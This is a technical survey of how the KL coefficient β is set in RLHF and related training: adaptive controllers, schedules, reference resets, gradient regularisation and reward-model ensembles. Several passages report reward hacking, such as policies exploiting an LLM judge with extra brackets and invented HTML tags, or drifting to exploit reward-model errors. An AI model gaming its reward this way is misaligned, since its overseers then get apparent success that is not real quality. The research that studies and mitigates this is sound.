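Suppose the target is 6 nats and the measured divergence is 9. The relative error is 0.5, which the rule caps at 0.2, so β grows by 0.1 × 0.2 = 2%. At that rate, β takes about 35 updates to double. Any divergence above 7.2 nats also raises β by 2%, which limits the effect of a single extreme measurement. Closer to the target, the change in β is proportional to the error, so a divergence of 6.6 nats raises β by 1%.

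Later papers changed how fast the coefficient adjusts. *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022) generally set K to 0.2. Korkmaz and del Rio Chanona (2025), in *Beyond Math, Code, and Logic*, went back to larger jumps when they trained 1B and 3B Llama models with GRPO to analyse scientific arguments. Their rule multiplies β by 1.5 when the divergence is more than 20% above the target, divides β by 1.5 when the divergence is more than 20% below it, and keeps β between 0.02 and 0.15.

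| Rule | KL 10% above target | KL 60% above target | Fewest updates to raise β fivefold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schulman and colleagues | no change | +100% | 3 |
| Ziegler and colleagues | +1% | +2% | 82 |
| *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* | +2% | +4% | 42 |
| Korkmaz and del Rio Chanona | no change | +50% | 4 |

Under the last of these rules, β can go from its lowest to its highest value in five updates, so it may spend much of a run at one limit or the other, where it acts as a constant.

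### β as a price

Constrained optimisation gives these rules a theoretical basis. Suppose the aim is to get the highest expected reward while keeping the KL divergence at or below d. The standard method introduces a Lagrange multiplier, a number that sets the cost of breaking the limit, and works with the expression

E[r] − β · (KL − d)

The policy tries to make this as large as possible, while β, which can't be negative, moves to make it as small as possible. If the divergence exceeds d, raising β lowers the expression, so β goes up. If the divergence is below d, β goes down, if necessary to zero. A simple version adds a small multiple of KL − d to β after each update. Multiplying instead of adding keeps β positive:

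new β = β · exp(α · (KL − d))

*PowerGenie* (2026), which trains a model to design power converters, uses this rule within fixed limits. Ziegler and colleagues' rule is nearly the same, but with a cap on each change.

At the solution, β equals the extra reward gained per additional nat of drift. If rewards under the reference model follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, the best policy within d nats gains √(2d) in reward, and β is 1/√(2d). For 6 nats, the gain is 3.46 and β is 0.29. Allowing a seventh nat raises the gain to 3.74, an increase of 0.28. If the standard deviation of the rewards doubled, the optimal policy would drift to 24 nats under a constant β of 0.29, whereas a controller would hold it at 6 by raising β to 0.58.

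The same theory also implies a limit on what a controller can achieve. If a policy is optimal for some constant β and has divergence d, no other policy within d nats can earn a higher reward, because that policy would also do better under the same β. A controller that settles at d nats therefore ends with the same optimal policy as a run that used the right constant throughout. The controller can save the developer a search for that constant, and it can compensate when the rewards or the length of responses change during training. Real runs usually stop short of the optimum, though, so the way β changed during training may still affect the result.

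### Using past errors and the current trend

Engineers often control machinery with a proportional–integral–derivative (PID) controller, which responds to the current error, the sum of past errors and the latest change in the error. Zhou (2026), in *Pixelis*, uses one to train an 8B vision-language model that answers questions about images and videos with tools such as zooming and text recognition:

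new β = β · (1 + 0.30 · e + 0.05 · I + 0.10 · (e − e_prev))

Here e is the current error, e_prev is the previous one, and I is the running sum of errors, which Zhou keeps between −5 and 5. The target is 0.15 nats per token, and β stays between 0.001 and 100. Zhou smooths the measured divergence and in practice divides the error by the target. Zhou also switches off the last term for the first 100 steps, because early jumps in the error would make it too large.

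Suppose the smoothed divergence rises from 0.165 to 0.18, so e goes from 0.1 to 0.2, and the running sum is 0.5. The three terms are then 0.06, 0.025 and 0.01, which add up to 0.095, so β grows by 9.5%.

The three terms determine β's percentage change, whereas in a textbook PID controller they would determine β itself. β therefore already accumulates past errors through the first term, and the running sum accumulates them again. This second accumulation corrects a lasting error faster but makes overshooting more likely. The term for the latest change counteracts this by slowing β's rise once the divergence starts to fall.

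Zhou reports that this controller settles faster and overshoots less than a purely proportional one. While the model adapted to new, unlabelled data, the median divergence was about 0.16 nats per token and the 95th percentile about 0.19. Without KL control, the divergence passed 0.40 and accuracy collapsed. This is good evidence that KL control limits drift in this set-up, but a constant β might have limited it too. Zhou measured divergence in this phase from a slow-moving average of the policy, so these figures don't give the total distance from the starting model.

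### Delay and overshoot

The policy takes time to respond to a new β, and the controller keeps changing β in the meantime. This is a problem from the first update, when the policy is identical to the reference model. Its KL divergence is then zero, so any controller with a positive target lowers β. With Ziegler and colleagues' rule and a target of 6 nats, β falls by 2% per update until the divergence reaches 4.8 nats. If that takes 100 updates, β will have dropped to 13% of its starting value, and the KL penalty will do very little to slow the policy as it approaches the target.

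β may then become too large. If the divergence stays above 7.2 nats for 100 updates, β grows about 7.2-fold. If doubling it would have been enough, β is now 3.6 times too large and needs at least 64 updates to come back down. Meanwhile, the penalty pushes the divergence below the target, and the cycle can start again. A smaller K reduces these swings but makes the controller slower to find the right β.

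A running sum of errors adds to the delay because new errors must first cancel the old ones. Suppose Zhou's sum reaches its limit of −5 early in a run, and the divergence then rises to 0.20 and stays there. By the formula, β would keep falling for eight more updates even though the policy had already drifted too far. Without a limit on the sum, β could fall for much longer.

Zhu, Sharma and colleagues (2023) may have seen a case of this in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment*. They trained a 125M-parameter policy using PPO with Ziegler and colleagues' controller and a starting β of 0.05. Midway through the run, the reward model's scores began to drop. They explain that the policy had drifted so far that the KL penalty outweighed the reward. Without KL control, PPO reached a higher reward at a much higher KL divergence.

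This was a single run with a small model, and a constant β would also have subtracted more from the reward as the policy drifted, so the changes in β may not have caused the instability. Zhu and colleagues also saw instability without the controller. In their other experiments, PPO was more stable with larger models, up to 6B parameters.

### Noisy measurements

The controller relies on an estimate of the KL divergence, computed from a batch of responses. The simplest estimate, the average log-ratio, can even be negative. Ziegler and colleagues' rule cuts β by 2% whenever the estimate is below 4.8 nats, including when it is negative. One such batch does no harm, but if a software fault made the estimate negative in every batch, β would halve about every 34 updates, however far the policy had drifted.

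An extreme KL estimate can change β more under rules that don't cap each change. In an illustrative case with α = 0.1, a target of 6 nats and an estimate of −5, *PowerGenie*'s formula would cut β by two thirds in one update, unless β reached its lower limit first.

A cap has its own drawback when the noise is lopsided. Suppose the target is 6 nats, nine batches have a divergence of 5 nats, and a tenth has 15. The average is on target, but Ziegler and colleagues' rule counts the tenth batch as if it were at 7.2, so β falls by about 12% over the ten updates and the penalty weakens.

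Smoothing reduces noise but adds delay. Zhou's moving average gives a weight of 0.9 to its previous value and 0.1 to the new measurement. This cuts the standard deviation of the noise by about 77% if the noise is independent across batches, but it also makes the average lag behind the true divergence by about nine updates.

### Choosing the target

Even a perfect controller needs a good target, and developers usually can't see at what KL divergence the gold reward peaks. A controller also pushes the KL divergence up whenever it is below the target. If the policy has learned everything useful by 3 nats and the target is 6, the controller keeps lowering β, which gives the policy more freedom to exploit errors in the reward. Korkmaz and del Rio Chanona's lower limit on β reduces this risk.

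A suitable target also depends on response length. Ziegler and colleagues' model wrote 24 tokens at a time, so a target of 6 nats allowed 0.25 nats per token. Zhu and colleagues used the same target in an experiment with answers of up to 128 tokens, which allowed only about 0.05 nats per token for the longest ones. If responses grow longer during a run, their total divergence rises and the controller increases β, even if the divergence per token has not changed.

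A KL target also doesn't distinguish useful drift from reward hacking. Korkmaz and del Rio Chanona included an adaptive penalty partly to prevent reward hacking, but their tests suggest it may not be enough. One task was to decide whether a sentence supports a claim, contradicts it or is irrelevant, and about 98% of the examples were irrelevant. When they removed the part of the reward that checks whether the reasoning is consistent, accuracy rose from 71.0% to 99.5%, but the F1 score, which here gives the rare answers more weight, fell from 43.2 to 33.3. They note that this is the expected result for a model that simply gives the most common answer.

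### Controllers against a tuned constant

Schulman and colleagues compared their rule with several constant values of β. They trained small neural networks to control simulated robots in seven tasks, with three random seeds per task. They scaled the scores so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result on each task gets 1.

| Method | Settings tried | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive β | Target of 0.003, 0.01 or 0.03 nats | 0.68, 0.74, 0.71 |
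| Constant β | 0.3, 1, 3 or 10 | 0.62, 0.71, 0.72, 0.69 |
| Clipping, no KL penalty | ε of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3 | 0.76, 0.82, 0.70 |
| Neither | none | −0.39 |

The best adaptive setting beat the best constant by only 0.02, and the paper gives no margin of error. The adaptive rule was not clearly easier to tune. Its scores varied by 0.06 over a tenfold range of targets, while scores with a constant β varied by 0.03 for β between 1 and 10. Clipping did better than both. The result may not carry over to RLHF, where the penalty limits total drift and the reward model makes errors that a policy can exploit.

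Zhu and colleagues provide a less direct comparison. Their algorithm, APA, uses a constant coefficient to hold the policy near the starting model. On a dataset of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, APA earned higher rewards than PPO with a controller at all three model sizes, over three seeds each. It also controlled the KL divergence at least as well, except at 6B, where PPO was slightly better. However, APA has a different loss function from PPO, so the constant coefficient may have had little to do with its success. The evaluation also used the same reward model as training, so it can't detect over-optimisation.

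The other papers use a controller without testing it against a tuned constant. Ziegler and colleagues used one because they needed comparable runs. Korkmaz and del Rio Chanona varied the parts of the reward but not the KL rule, and Zhou compared KL control with no control. The main argument for controllers in RLHF is therefore convenience.

### Adjusting β without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, and it has a β of its own. It starts from the formula for the optimal policy, which can be rearranged to express the reward through the policy:

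r(x, y) = β · log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β · log Z(x)

In the difference between two responses to the same prompt, Z(x) cancels. Putting that difference into the Bradley–Terry model gives the loss for a pair:

−log σ(β · M), with M = log(π(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x))

The margin M measures how much more the policy has moved towards the preferred response than towards the rejected one. The loss pushes M upward with a force of β · σ(−βM). At the start, when M is zero, this force is β/2, so a larger β makes the policy move faster. But a larger β also makes the force fade sooner as M grows. The force is stronger with β = 0.2 than with β = 0.1 until M reaches about 8.8 nats, and weaker after that.

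*Adaptive KL Control for Direct Preference Optimization in Instruction-Following LLMs* (Chai, 2026) describes DualLoop-DPO, a method that adjusts β with two loops. A fast loop raises β on batches where the model is uncertain, multiplying it by 1 + 4H, where H measures the batch's entropy. A slow loop multiplies the underlying β by exp(0.01 · e) at each step, where e is the relative error of a smoothed KL divergence from its target of 0.04. The slow loop leaves the underlying β unchanged when the error is less than 10% and keeps it between 0.05 and 2.

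The slow loop may sometimes change β in the wrong direction. It raises β when the policy has drifted too far, but Chai argues that a high β causes too much drift. Raising β is right for a long run, where a larger β holds the final policy closer to the reference model. Early in training it could speed up the drift instead, and Chai's runs lasted only 120 steps. Even if the divergence were twice the target for all 120 steps, the loop would raise β only 3.3-fold.

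Chai trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 300 preference pairs, and GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash compared the responses to 200 new prompts. DualLoop-DPO won 86.3% of comparisons against the best of three constant values of β and 86.0% against a β that followed a fixed schedule. Removing the smoothing cut its win rate from 86% to 78%, and removing the fast loop cut it to 80%.

Chai also compared DualLoop-DPO with two earlier methods. β-DPO (2024) adapts β to the margins in each batch, and ε-DPO (2025) estimates how β should change by perturbing it. DualLoop-DPO won about 91% of comparisons against each method with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, but only about 64% with Gemini.

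These gains look suspiciously large for so little training. Chai tried constants of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, and the largest did best, so a still larger one might have done better. DualLoop-DPO could reach such values, since its starting β of 0.1 becomes 0.3 on a batch with H = 0.5. Some of its advantage may therefore come from a higher average β rather than from the adjustments.

The win rates are also hard to reconcile with each other. In an earlier test on 50 prompts, the model trained with the best constant coefficient beat the untrained model about 88% of the time. If DualLoop-DPO beats that constant-coefficient model 86% of the time, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that it should beat the untrained model about 98% of the time, but the measured figure was 87%. The judges may have been responding to differences in style that don't fit a single scale of quality. All the results come from one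 random seed. On a set of safety prompts, the judges preferred DualLoop-DPO to the untrained model only 30.5% of the time.

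## Do planned schedules and reference resets beat a constant coefficient?

A KL schedule sets in advance how β changes with the step number. A reference reset can leave β unchanged and replace the reference model with the current policy, which returns the penalty to zero. In the few published comparisons, a falling β did somewhat better than a constant one. Resets sometimes did much better than either, but the results vary a lot between tasks and models.

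### Falling, stepwise and rising schedules

The usual argument for lowering β during training is that the policy needs the most restraint early on, when a few lucky successes can narrow its range of responses too soon. Later, the same penalty may hold back further improvement. β can fall smoothly or in steps. The argument for raising β is that a reward model is most reliable on responses like those in its training data, so β could start low and rise as the policy's responses become less like them. The experiments below test only falling schedules, so they provide no evidence about rising ones.

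If the reference model is fixed, only the final value of β affects the optimum, as with a controller. Any benefit of a schedule must therefore come from the path the policy takes during training or from stopping before it reaches the optimum. For example, a schedule that ends at zero has the same optimum as a run with no penalty.

*ReToolSQL* (Kakkar, Dhir et al., 2026) used a stepwise schedule to train models that answer questions by querying a database. β was 0.005 for the first 40 steps, 0.001 for the next 40 and zero after that. With a small Gemma 4 model, accuracy was 2.09 percentage points higher under this schedule than with β = 0 throughout. Without a penalty, the policy's entropy collapsed within 40 steps and accuracy stalled. With the schedule, entropy fell about half as fast and the policy was still improving after step 100. This suggests that the effect of an early penalty can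 last after the penalty is removed. But the paper didn't test a constant β above zero, which might have done just as well.

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *KDRL*, did compare a schedule with constant values. They trained a 1.5B model on mathematics with GRPO and lowered β by the same amount at each step:

β = max(0.005 − 0.00005 · step, 0.001)

β therefore reaches its minimum after 80 steps. The schedule gave an average score of 57.2 on six benchmarks, compared with 56.8 for a constant β of 0.002 and 54.6 for GRPO without the KL term. It beat the constant on five of the six. A constant of 0.005 made responses grow so quickly that many hit the length limit, while 0.001 made too little use of the KL term.

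This is only indirect evidence for RLHF, because Xu and colleagues measured the KL divergence from a stronger 7B teacher instead of the starting model. The teacher averaged 72.5 on the same benchmarks, so moving towards it was itself an improvement. Lowering β shifted the emphasis from imitating the teacher to earning rewards. In ordinary RLHF, the penalty pulls the policy back towards the weaker model it started from, and there is less reason for a strong pull at the start, when the two are identical.

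### What a reset does to the optimum

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show that resets and schedules are closely related. Divide a run into stages, with a reset after each one, and suppose that every stage reaches its optimum. Let π₀ be the original reference model. Leaving out the constants that make the probabilities sum to 1, the formula for the optimal policy gives

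π₁ ∝ π₀ · exp(r/β)

π₂ ∝ π₁ · exp(r/β) ∝ π₀ · exp(2r/β)

and, after i stages,

πᵢ ∝ π₀ · exp(i · r/β) = π₀ · exp(r/(β/i))

This is also the optimum of a single stage that starts from the original reference with a coefficient of β/i. For example, suppose two responses are equally likely at first and their rewards differ by 1. With β = 0.5, the first stage makes the higher-reward response e² (about 7) times as likely as the other. After three stages the ratio is e⁶ (about 403), the same as after a single stage with β = 0.5/3 ≈ 0.167.

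Resets therefore remove the limit on total drift. If rewards under the original model follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and β = 1, each stage moves the optimal policy 0.5 nats from its latest reference. After ten stages, the policy is 50 nats from the original model. The charted KL divergence drops to zero at every reset, so anyone who uses resets with a learned reward model should also track divergence from the original model.

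### Resets in long reasoning runs

NVIDIA's ProRL (2025) popularized resets for training on checkable answers. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a 2024 survey since updated, the aim was to stop the KL term from dominating the objective after a few hundred steps and stalling the policy. *Scaling Up RL*, a more detailed report by an overlapping NVIDIA team, describes training a 1.5B model in eight consecutive runs and resetting the reference model when validation scores fell or stopped improving. When the team simply extended the first run, scores on competitive programming problems dropped sharply. After a reset, training with the same settings became stable again and scores kept rising.

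The new reference may not have been responsible. The team also cleared the optimiser's state, including its running averages of past gradients, and this alone might have restored stability. Between later runs, they also changed the training data, the reward, the number of responses per prompt and the length limit.

The coefficient β was only 0.0001, which also casts doubt on the explanation that the KL term dominates. The penalty was a k3 loss, so on a token that the policy has made more likely, its gradient coefficient can't exceed β, whereas advantages are typically around 1. The penalty could match an advantage of 1 only on a token that is about 10,000 times as likely under the reference model as under the policy. Advantages partly cancel across responses, so the penalty's relative effect may be larger in total than on individual tokens, but a smaller β would have been an obvious alternative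 to test.

### Resets against a tuned constant and a schedule

Ackermann and colleagues made that comparison with a learned reward model, training policies to write TL;DR summaries. They used an 8B reward model as the gold standard, both to label the pairs for training the proxy reward models and to judge the final summaries. They trained the policies with a variant of GRPO, and the runs with resets had one every 200 steps. The table gives the percentage of summaries that the gold model scored higher than the dataset's reference summaries.

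| Method | Pythia 1B | Pythia 2.8B | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 17.8 | 25.6 | 16.4 | 28.1 |
| GRPO, constant β | 62.2 | 68.5 | 54.1 | 82.5 |
| GRPO with resets | 78.1 | 76.4 | 70.2 | 82.0 |
| DPO | 45.9 | 68.0 | 48.5 | 71.6 |
| DPO with resets | 45.5 | 66.6 | 49.7 | 73.4 |

Resets added 8 to 16 points for three of the four policies. They didn't help the 1.5B Qwen model, which already did very well with a constant β.

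A weaker penalty does not fully explain the better results. For the 1B Pythia model, the researchers tried constant β values from 0.03 to 0.08, and none matched the gold scores that resets achieved. They also tested a schedule that kept the original reference and used β/i in stage i, so a starting value of 0.3 would fall to 0.15, then 0.1. By the derivation above, this schedule has the same optimum as resets at every stage. It clearly beat a constant β but fell short of resets. The paper shows this result only as a plot, and only for the 1B model.

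A run with resets and β = 0.3 should have the same optimum after five stages as a run with a constant β of 0.06. After 1,200 steps, the two had similar proxy rewards, but the run with resets had a much higher gold reward, so they had learned different policies. These 1,200 steps are actually six stages, which correspond to β = 0.05, but the difference is small. Gao and colleagues had found that a KL penalty made no difference to the gold reward at a given KL divergence, whereas resets did seem to improve the trade-off between the two here.

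The advantage largely disappeared on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions for which GPT-4.1 Nano supplied both the preference labels and the final judgements. Models trained with resets won 17.4% of comparisons with reference responses at 0.5B, 27.1% at 1.5B and 49.2% at 3B. Models trained with a constant β won 16.9%, 27.6% and 52.8% at the same sizes. This was a weaker test of resets because the 0.5B and 3B runs lasted at most 500 steps, enough for only two resets at the usual interval.

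When the researchers repeated the whole procedure for the 1.5B model with new random seeds, resets did worse than a constant β in one repetition (22.3% versus 25.1%) and better in the other (42.4% versus 38.5%). The better result came with the most accurate of the three reward models. That would make sense if resets mainly let the policy move further from its starting point, which helps only while the reward model remains reliable. The TL;DR reward models were trained on about 278,000 pairs, compared with 43,000 to 86,000 for AlpacaFarm, so they may also have been more reliable.

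### Other moving references

The last row of the table is Trust Region DPO (2025), which replaces DPO's reference model with the current policy at regular intervals. It was originally meant to counter a side effect of DPO, which often lowers the probability of both the preferred and the rejected response. In these tests it was slightly worse than ordinary DPO for both Pythia models and slightly better for both Qwen models. Ackermann and colleagues suggest that resets help less here because DPO has no separate reward model with errors to avoid.

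Elastic Reset (2023) resets the policy instead of the reference. It keeps a running average of the policy's weights. At regular intervals it replaces the policy with this average, then sets the average back to the initial model. Each reset therefore undoes part of the policy's drift, whereas a reference reset leaves the policy unchanged and measures later drift from the new reference.

The running average can also serve as the reference, as in Zhou's experiments with unlabelled data. If each update moves the reference 1% of the way to the policy, and the policy moves at a steady speed, the reference trails the policy by about 100 updates. The penalty then depends mostly on how fast the policy is moving, so the policy can drift any distance from the starting model if it moves slowly. Resetting the reference at every update is the extreme case and gives the penalty in the original PPO paper.

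Some algorithms have a moving reference without an explicit penalty. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, analyse the loss used for Moonshot AI's Kimi K1.5 and K2:

(β · log(π(y|x)/π_t(y|x)) − (r(x, y) − r̄(x)))²

Here π_t is the policy that generated the current batch and r̄(x) is its average reward on the prompt. If a response scores 1 point above average and β = 0.5, the loss pushes its log-ratio towards 2 nats and no further. Kimi K2's loss still ties the policy to a recent version of itself, even if, as Lambert says, there is no separate reference model.

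### Why the route matters

If resets and a β/i schedule have the same optimum, the difference between them must arise during training. Huang and colleagues show how a policy can lose its best responses even while its average reward rises. A simple policy with one adjustable number per answer might give the best answer, worth 1 point, 10% of the time, a decent answer worth 0.9 points 70% of the time, and a useless answer worth 0 points 20% of the time. Both good answers beat the average of 0.73, but the policy samples the decent one seven times as often, so an update raises its number more. With a learning rate of 1, one update raises the average reward to 0.76 while the best answer's share falls from 10% to 9.7%.

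In the worst case that Huang and colleagues construct, this continues until the policy almost never samples the best answer, although the initial model gave it at least one time in six. Training then stalls because the policy needs samples of that answer to learn from. The number of updates needed to get within ε of the maximum reward grows exponentially with 1/√ε, even with exact gradients. A penalty for moving away from the initial model doesn't prevent this, because it has to be weak to allow a near-optimal policy, and a weak penalty has little effect until the best answer is already very rare.

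Resets avoid the dilemma by allowing a strong penalty. With β = 1, the exact optimum in the example gives the best answer 12.4% of the time, and the next stage can build on that. If every stage comes close enough to its optimum, then after T stages the policy falls short of the maximum reward by at most

β · log(2C)/T

where C is the average number of samples the initial model needs to produce a best response. With C = 6 and β = 0.1, 25 stages are enough to come within 0.01. But the theorem's definition of "close enough" is extremely strict. In this example, each stage would have to end within about a millionth of a nat of its optimum, while Huang and colleagues note that developers commonly take only one to four gradient steps before collecting new responses. The condition is sufficient rather than necessary, so looser stages may also work. The guarantees for complete algorithms mostly cover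 simplified policies that learn weights on fixed features.

This theory concerns how quickly a policy maximises the reward it is given. If the reward model scores a bad response highest, preserving the chance of finding that response doesn't help. The theory therefore can't explain why resets in the TL;DR experiment produced a higher gold reward at about the same proxy reward.

Ackermann and colleagues attribute that result to the shape of the reward around the policy. They argue that real quality seldom changes abruptly between similar responses, so a narrow spike in the proxy reward is probably an error, and a policy on a broad plateau is less likely to be exploiting such an error. In a run with the 1B Pythia model, the gradient jumped after each reset while the reward climbed. Once the reward levelled off, the gradient shrank, and small random changes to the policy's weights reduced the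 reward less. The reward model also predicted the gold model's preferences between the policy's responses more accurately. These changes happened together, but that doesn't prove that one caused another. Longer stages generally worked better, which supports the explanation, although 400 steps per stage took too much compute.

### Penalising the gradient directly

If resets work by leading the policy to flatter regions, a more direct method is to penalise large gradients. Gradient regularisation does this by subtracting a multiple of the gradient's squared length from the objective. Suppose two peaks in the reward are equally high, but one curves ten times as sharply. At the same small distance from the top, the sharper peak is ten times as steep, so its penalty is 100 times as large.

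Computing the penalty's exact gradient would be expensive, so the method approximates it with two ordinary gradients. It computes the gradient g of the training loss, moves the weights slightly in the direction that increases the loss, and computes a second gradient g′ there. It then restores the weights and updates them with

g + γ · (g′ − g)/ε

where ε sets the size of the trial move and γ the strength of the regularisation. In the mathematics experiments both were 0.001, so apart from the clipping of large gradients, the formula reduces to g′. The second gradient raised the time for an update from 60 to 150 milliseconds on eight GPUs, which is small next to the 7.4 seconds needed to generate the responses.

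On AlpacaFarm, gradient regularisation without any KL penalty won 18.5%, 29.2% and 59.2% of comparisons at the three sizes, more than either a constant β or resets. In repeat runs with new seeds, resets beat gradient regularisation only with the most accurate reward model, by 42.4% to 40.2%.

Ackermann and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5 policies on GSM8K with two kinds of reward. One used fixed rules to check the answer and its format. The other replaced the answer check with a 1.5B language-model judge, which was given the correct answer and scored each solution from 1 to 5. The table gives the percentage of test questions answered correctly.

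| Reward and policy | Before training | No regularisation | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules, 0.5B | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| Rules, 1.5B | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |
| Judge, 0.5B | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| Judge, 1.5B | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |

With rule-based rewards, the KL penalty made the smaller policy less accurate and left the larger one almost unchanged. It prevented the larger policy from collapsing when the judge provided the reward. Without regularisation, policies learned to exploit the judge by adding extra brackets and invented HTML tags. Giving the judge the correct answers did not prevent this, although it had kept training stable in Rentschler and Roberts's experiment. These results support the view that a KL penalty is worthwhile mainly when the policy can exploit the reward.

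The comparison may be unfair to the KL penalty, because the researchers took its coefficient of 0.05 from their RLHF experiments without tuning it, and smaller values tend to work better on reasoning tasks. They didn't tune γ here either, but they tried two learning rates for gradient regularisation and chose the better one. The 0.5B results are averages over three seeds. The paper doesn't report results for resets on GSM8K.

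Gradient regularisation also helped on harder mathematics problems with a rule-based reward, raising a 1.5B policy's accuracy from 54.8% to 57.6%. On the hardest fifth of the questions, the unregularised policy improved from 11.7% to 15.2% in 250 steps, then slipped to 14.3% by step 1,000 as it concentrated on easier questions. The regularised policy reached 16.2%.

The method's theory assumes that responses vary continuously, though text is discrete, and that reward errors form sharp peaks. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that gradient regularisation could worsen reward hacking if the proxy reward is wrong across a broad, flat region, though they did not observe this. A reward model that overrates all long summaries by about the same amount could have such a region.

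## What happens when ensembles and KL control are combined?

An ensemble changes the reward, and the KL coefficient β determines how strongly the policy responds to it, so the effect of each depends on the other. Few researchers have varied both, and differences in reward scale make some of their comparisons hard to interpret.

### How β changes the penalty for disagreement

Suppose the reward is m − λD, the mean of the judges' scores minus λ times their variance. Putting this into the formula for the optimal policy gives

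π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(m/β) · exp(−λD/β)

Finally, lowering β strengthens the variance penalty even if λ stays the same. In the earlier worked example, one judge in five scored Response B far above the others, so its scores have a variance of 1.96. With λ = 0.5, the response loses 0.98 points, which multiplies its weight by about 0.38 at β = 1 and by about 0.00006 at β = 0.1.

Lowering β also amplifies everything else in the reward, including errors that all the judges share. The table compares B with response A, on which the judges agreed, assuming the reference model is equally likely to write either.

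| Reward | Optimal policy at β = 1 | Optimal policy at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Favours B, 1.2 to 1 | Favours B, 7.4 to 1 |
| Variance penalty, λ = 0.5 | Favours A, 2.2 to 1 | Favours A, about 2,200 to 1 |
| The same, if every judge overrates B by one more point | Favours B, 1.3 to 1 | Favours B, 10 to 1 |

A variance penalty can make a small β safer, but only against errors on which the judges disagree.

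The interaction is even stronger if λ depends on β. Hahami and colleagues suggest λ = 1/(2β), which makes the last factor exp(−D/(2β²)), so halving β quadruples the exponent. For response B, the factor is still 0.38 at β = 1 but about 3 × 10⁻⁴³ at β = 0.1.

Each judge alone would give a response the weight exp(r_j/β), and the aggregation rules differ in how they average these weights. Training on the mean score gives the response their geometric mean. The full pessimistic formula of Hahami and colleagues gives the harmonic mean, and their optimistic formula gives the arithmetic mean. At β = 1, the five judges' weights for B are about 148, 4.5, 5.0, 4.1 and 4.5. Their arithmetic mean is 33, their geometric mean 9.0 and their harmonic mean 5.5. A gets between 7.3 and 7.5 under all three, so only the harmonic mean puts it ahead of B. The three means converge as β grows, which is why Hahami and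 colleagues consider the mean score good enough under a strong KL penalty.

### What the KL penalty misses

Zhai and colleagues argue that a KL penalty is weakest on some of the responses where it is most needed. The penalty on a sampled response is β · log(π/π_ref), which is zero if the policy and the reference model are equally likely to write it, however bad the response is. Suppose β = 0.1 and the judges overrate a rare, bad response by 2 points. The KL penalty cancels this error only once the policy is e²⁰, or about 485 million, times as likely as the reference model to write the response. If the judges disagree about the response, a disagreement penalty applies the first time the policy samples it.

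Zhai and colleagues therefore use both penalties, each with its own coefficient. They subtract the standard deviation of the judges' scores from the reward, and apply the KL penalty as a separate loss to keep the two from interfering. They measure disagreement relative to its average over all earlier samples, so a response with average disagreement receives no disagreement penalty.

### Why equal coefficients can make an unfair comparison

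Averaging several judges usually shrinks the spread of the rewards, because some of their errors cancel. The same β then restrains the policy more strongly. Researchers who compare an ensemble with a single judge at the same β may therefore be changing the effective strength of the KL penalty as well as the reward.

Suppose true quality has a variance of 1 under the reference model, and each judge adds an independent error with the same variance. One judge's scores then have a variance of 2, and the mean of five judges' scores has a variance of 1.2. If everything follows a normal distribution, a reward with variance s² moves the optimal policy s²/(2β²) nats from the reference model and raises the proxy reward by s²/β. True quality rises by 1/β with one judge or five, because the errors are independent of true quality.

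| Reward | β | KL divergence | Proxy gain | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 0.5 | 4.0 nats | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Mean of five judges | 0.5 | 2.4 nats | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| Mean of five judges | 0.39 | 4.0 nats | 3.1 | 2.6 |

The ensemble seems to add nothing to quality when compared with a single critique model at the same β, but it adds 29% at the same KL divergence. Comparing at the same β can also overstate the ensemble's benefit when the gold reward eventually falls. The ensemble may then look better only because its policy drifted less, which a larger β would have achieved with a single critique model.

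The spread of rewards can also affect how fast the policy moves. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) builds on a theoretical link between the gradient of the RLHF objective and the variance of the rewards. Doubling every reward quadruples that variance, so two policies trained for the same number of steps may have moved very different distances.

Conservative rules can instead widen the spread of scores across responses. In the earlier worked example, the standard deviation across the three responses rises from 0.09 for the mean scores to 0.45 with a variance penalty of λ = 0.5. Researchers therefore can't assume that an ensemble acts like a larger β.

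One solution is to rescale the rewards to the same spread, as is common when comparing reward models. Another is to compare policies at the same KL divergence, for example by giving a KL controller the same target in every run. Researchers can also tune β separately for each method, as long as every method gets a similar number of attempts.

### How much KL penalty does an ensemble need?

Coste and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that an ensemble can reduce the need for a KL penalty. With 25% of the preference labels flipped, they trained 1.4B policies on 44M reward models at several constant values of β. Policies trained on a single reward model stopped over-optimising only at β = 0.2, which considerably reduced their performance. With the minimum score or the variance penalty, β = 0.01 was enough to prevent over-optimisation and did not noticeably reduce performance.

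The twentyfold difference applies only to the penalty needed to stop the gold reward from falling. For their main comparison, Coste and colleagues chose the β that gave each method the highest final gold reward. With noisy labels, this was 0.01 for the single models and the conservative rules, and 0.1 for the mean of the ensemble. A policy trained on a single model therefore reached a higher final gold reward with some over-optimisation than with a penalty strong enough to prevent it.

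This tuning makes the comparison fairer than using the same β for every method. Averaged over three PPO seeds, policies trained with the variance penalty beat those trained on single reward models on 63.0% of prompts when the labels were noisy and 60.2% when they were clean. The conservative rules matched or beat the average single model across the whole range of β, and their advantage was largest at small values. The sweep over β used only one PPO seed, although its single-model results are averages over five reward models.

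The conservative ensembles also remained stable when Coste and colleagues extended training with β = 0.01 from 3,000 to 10,000 steps. But randomly flipped labels are a favourable test, and if the ensemble members shared more of their errors, a β of 0.01 might not be enough to keep training stable.

### Ensembles that did worse than one model

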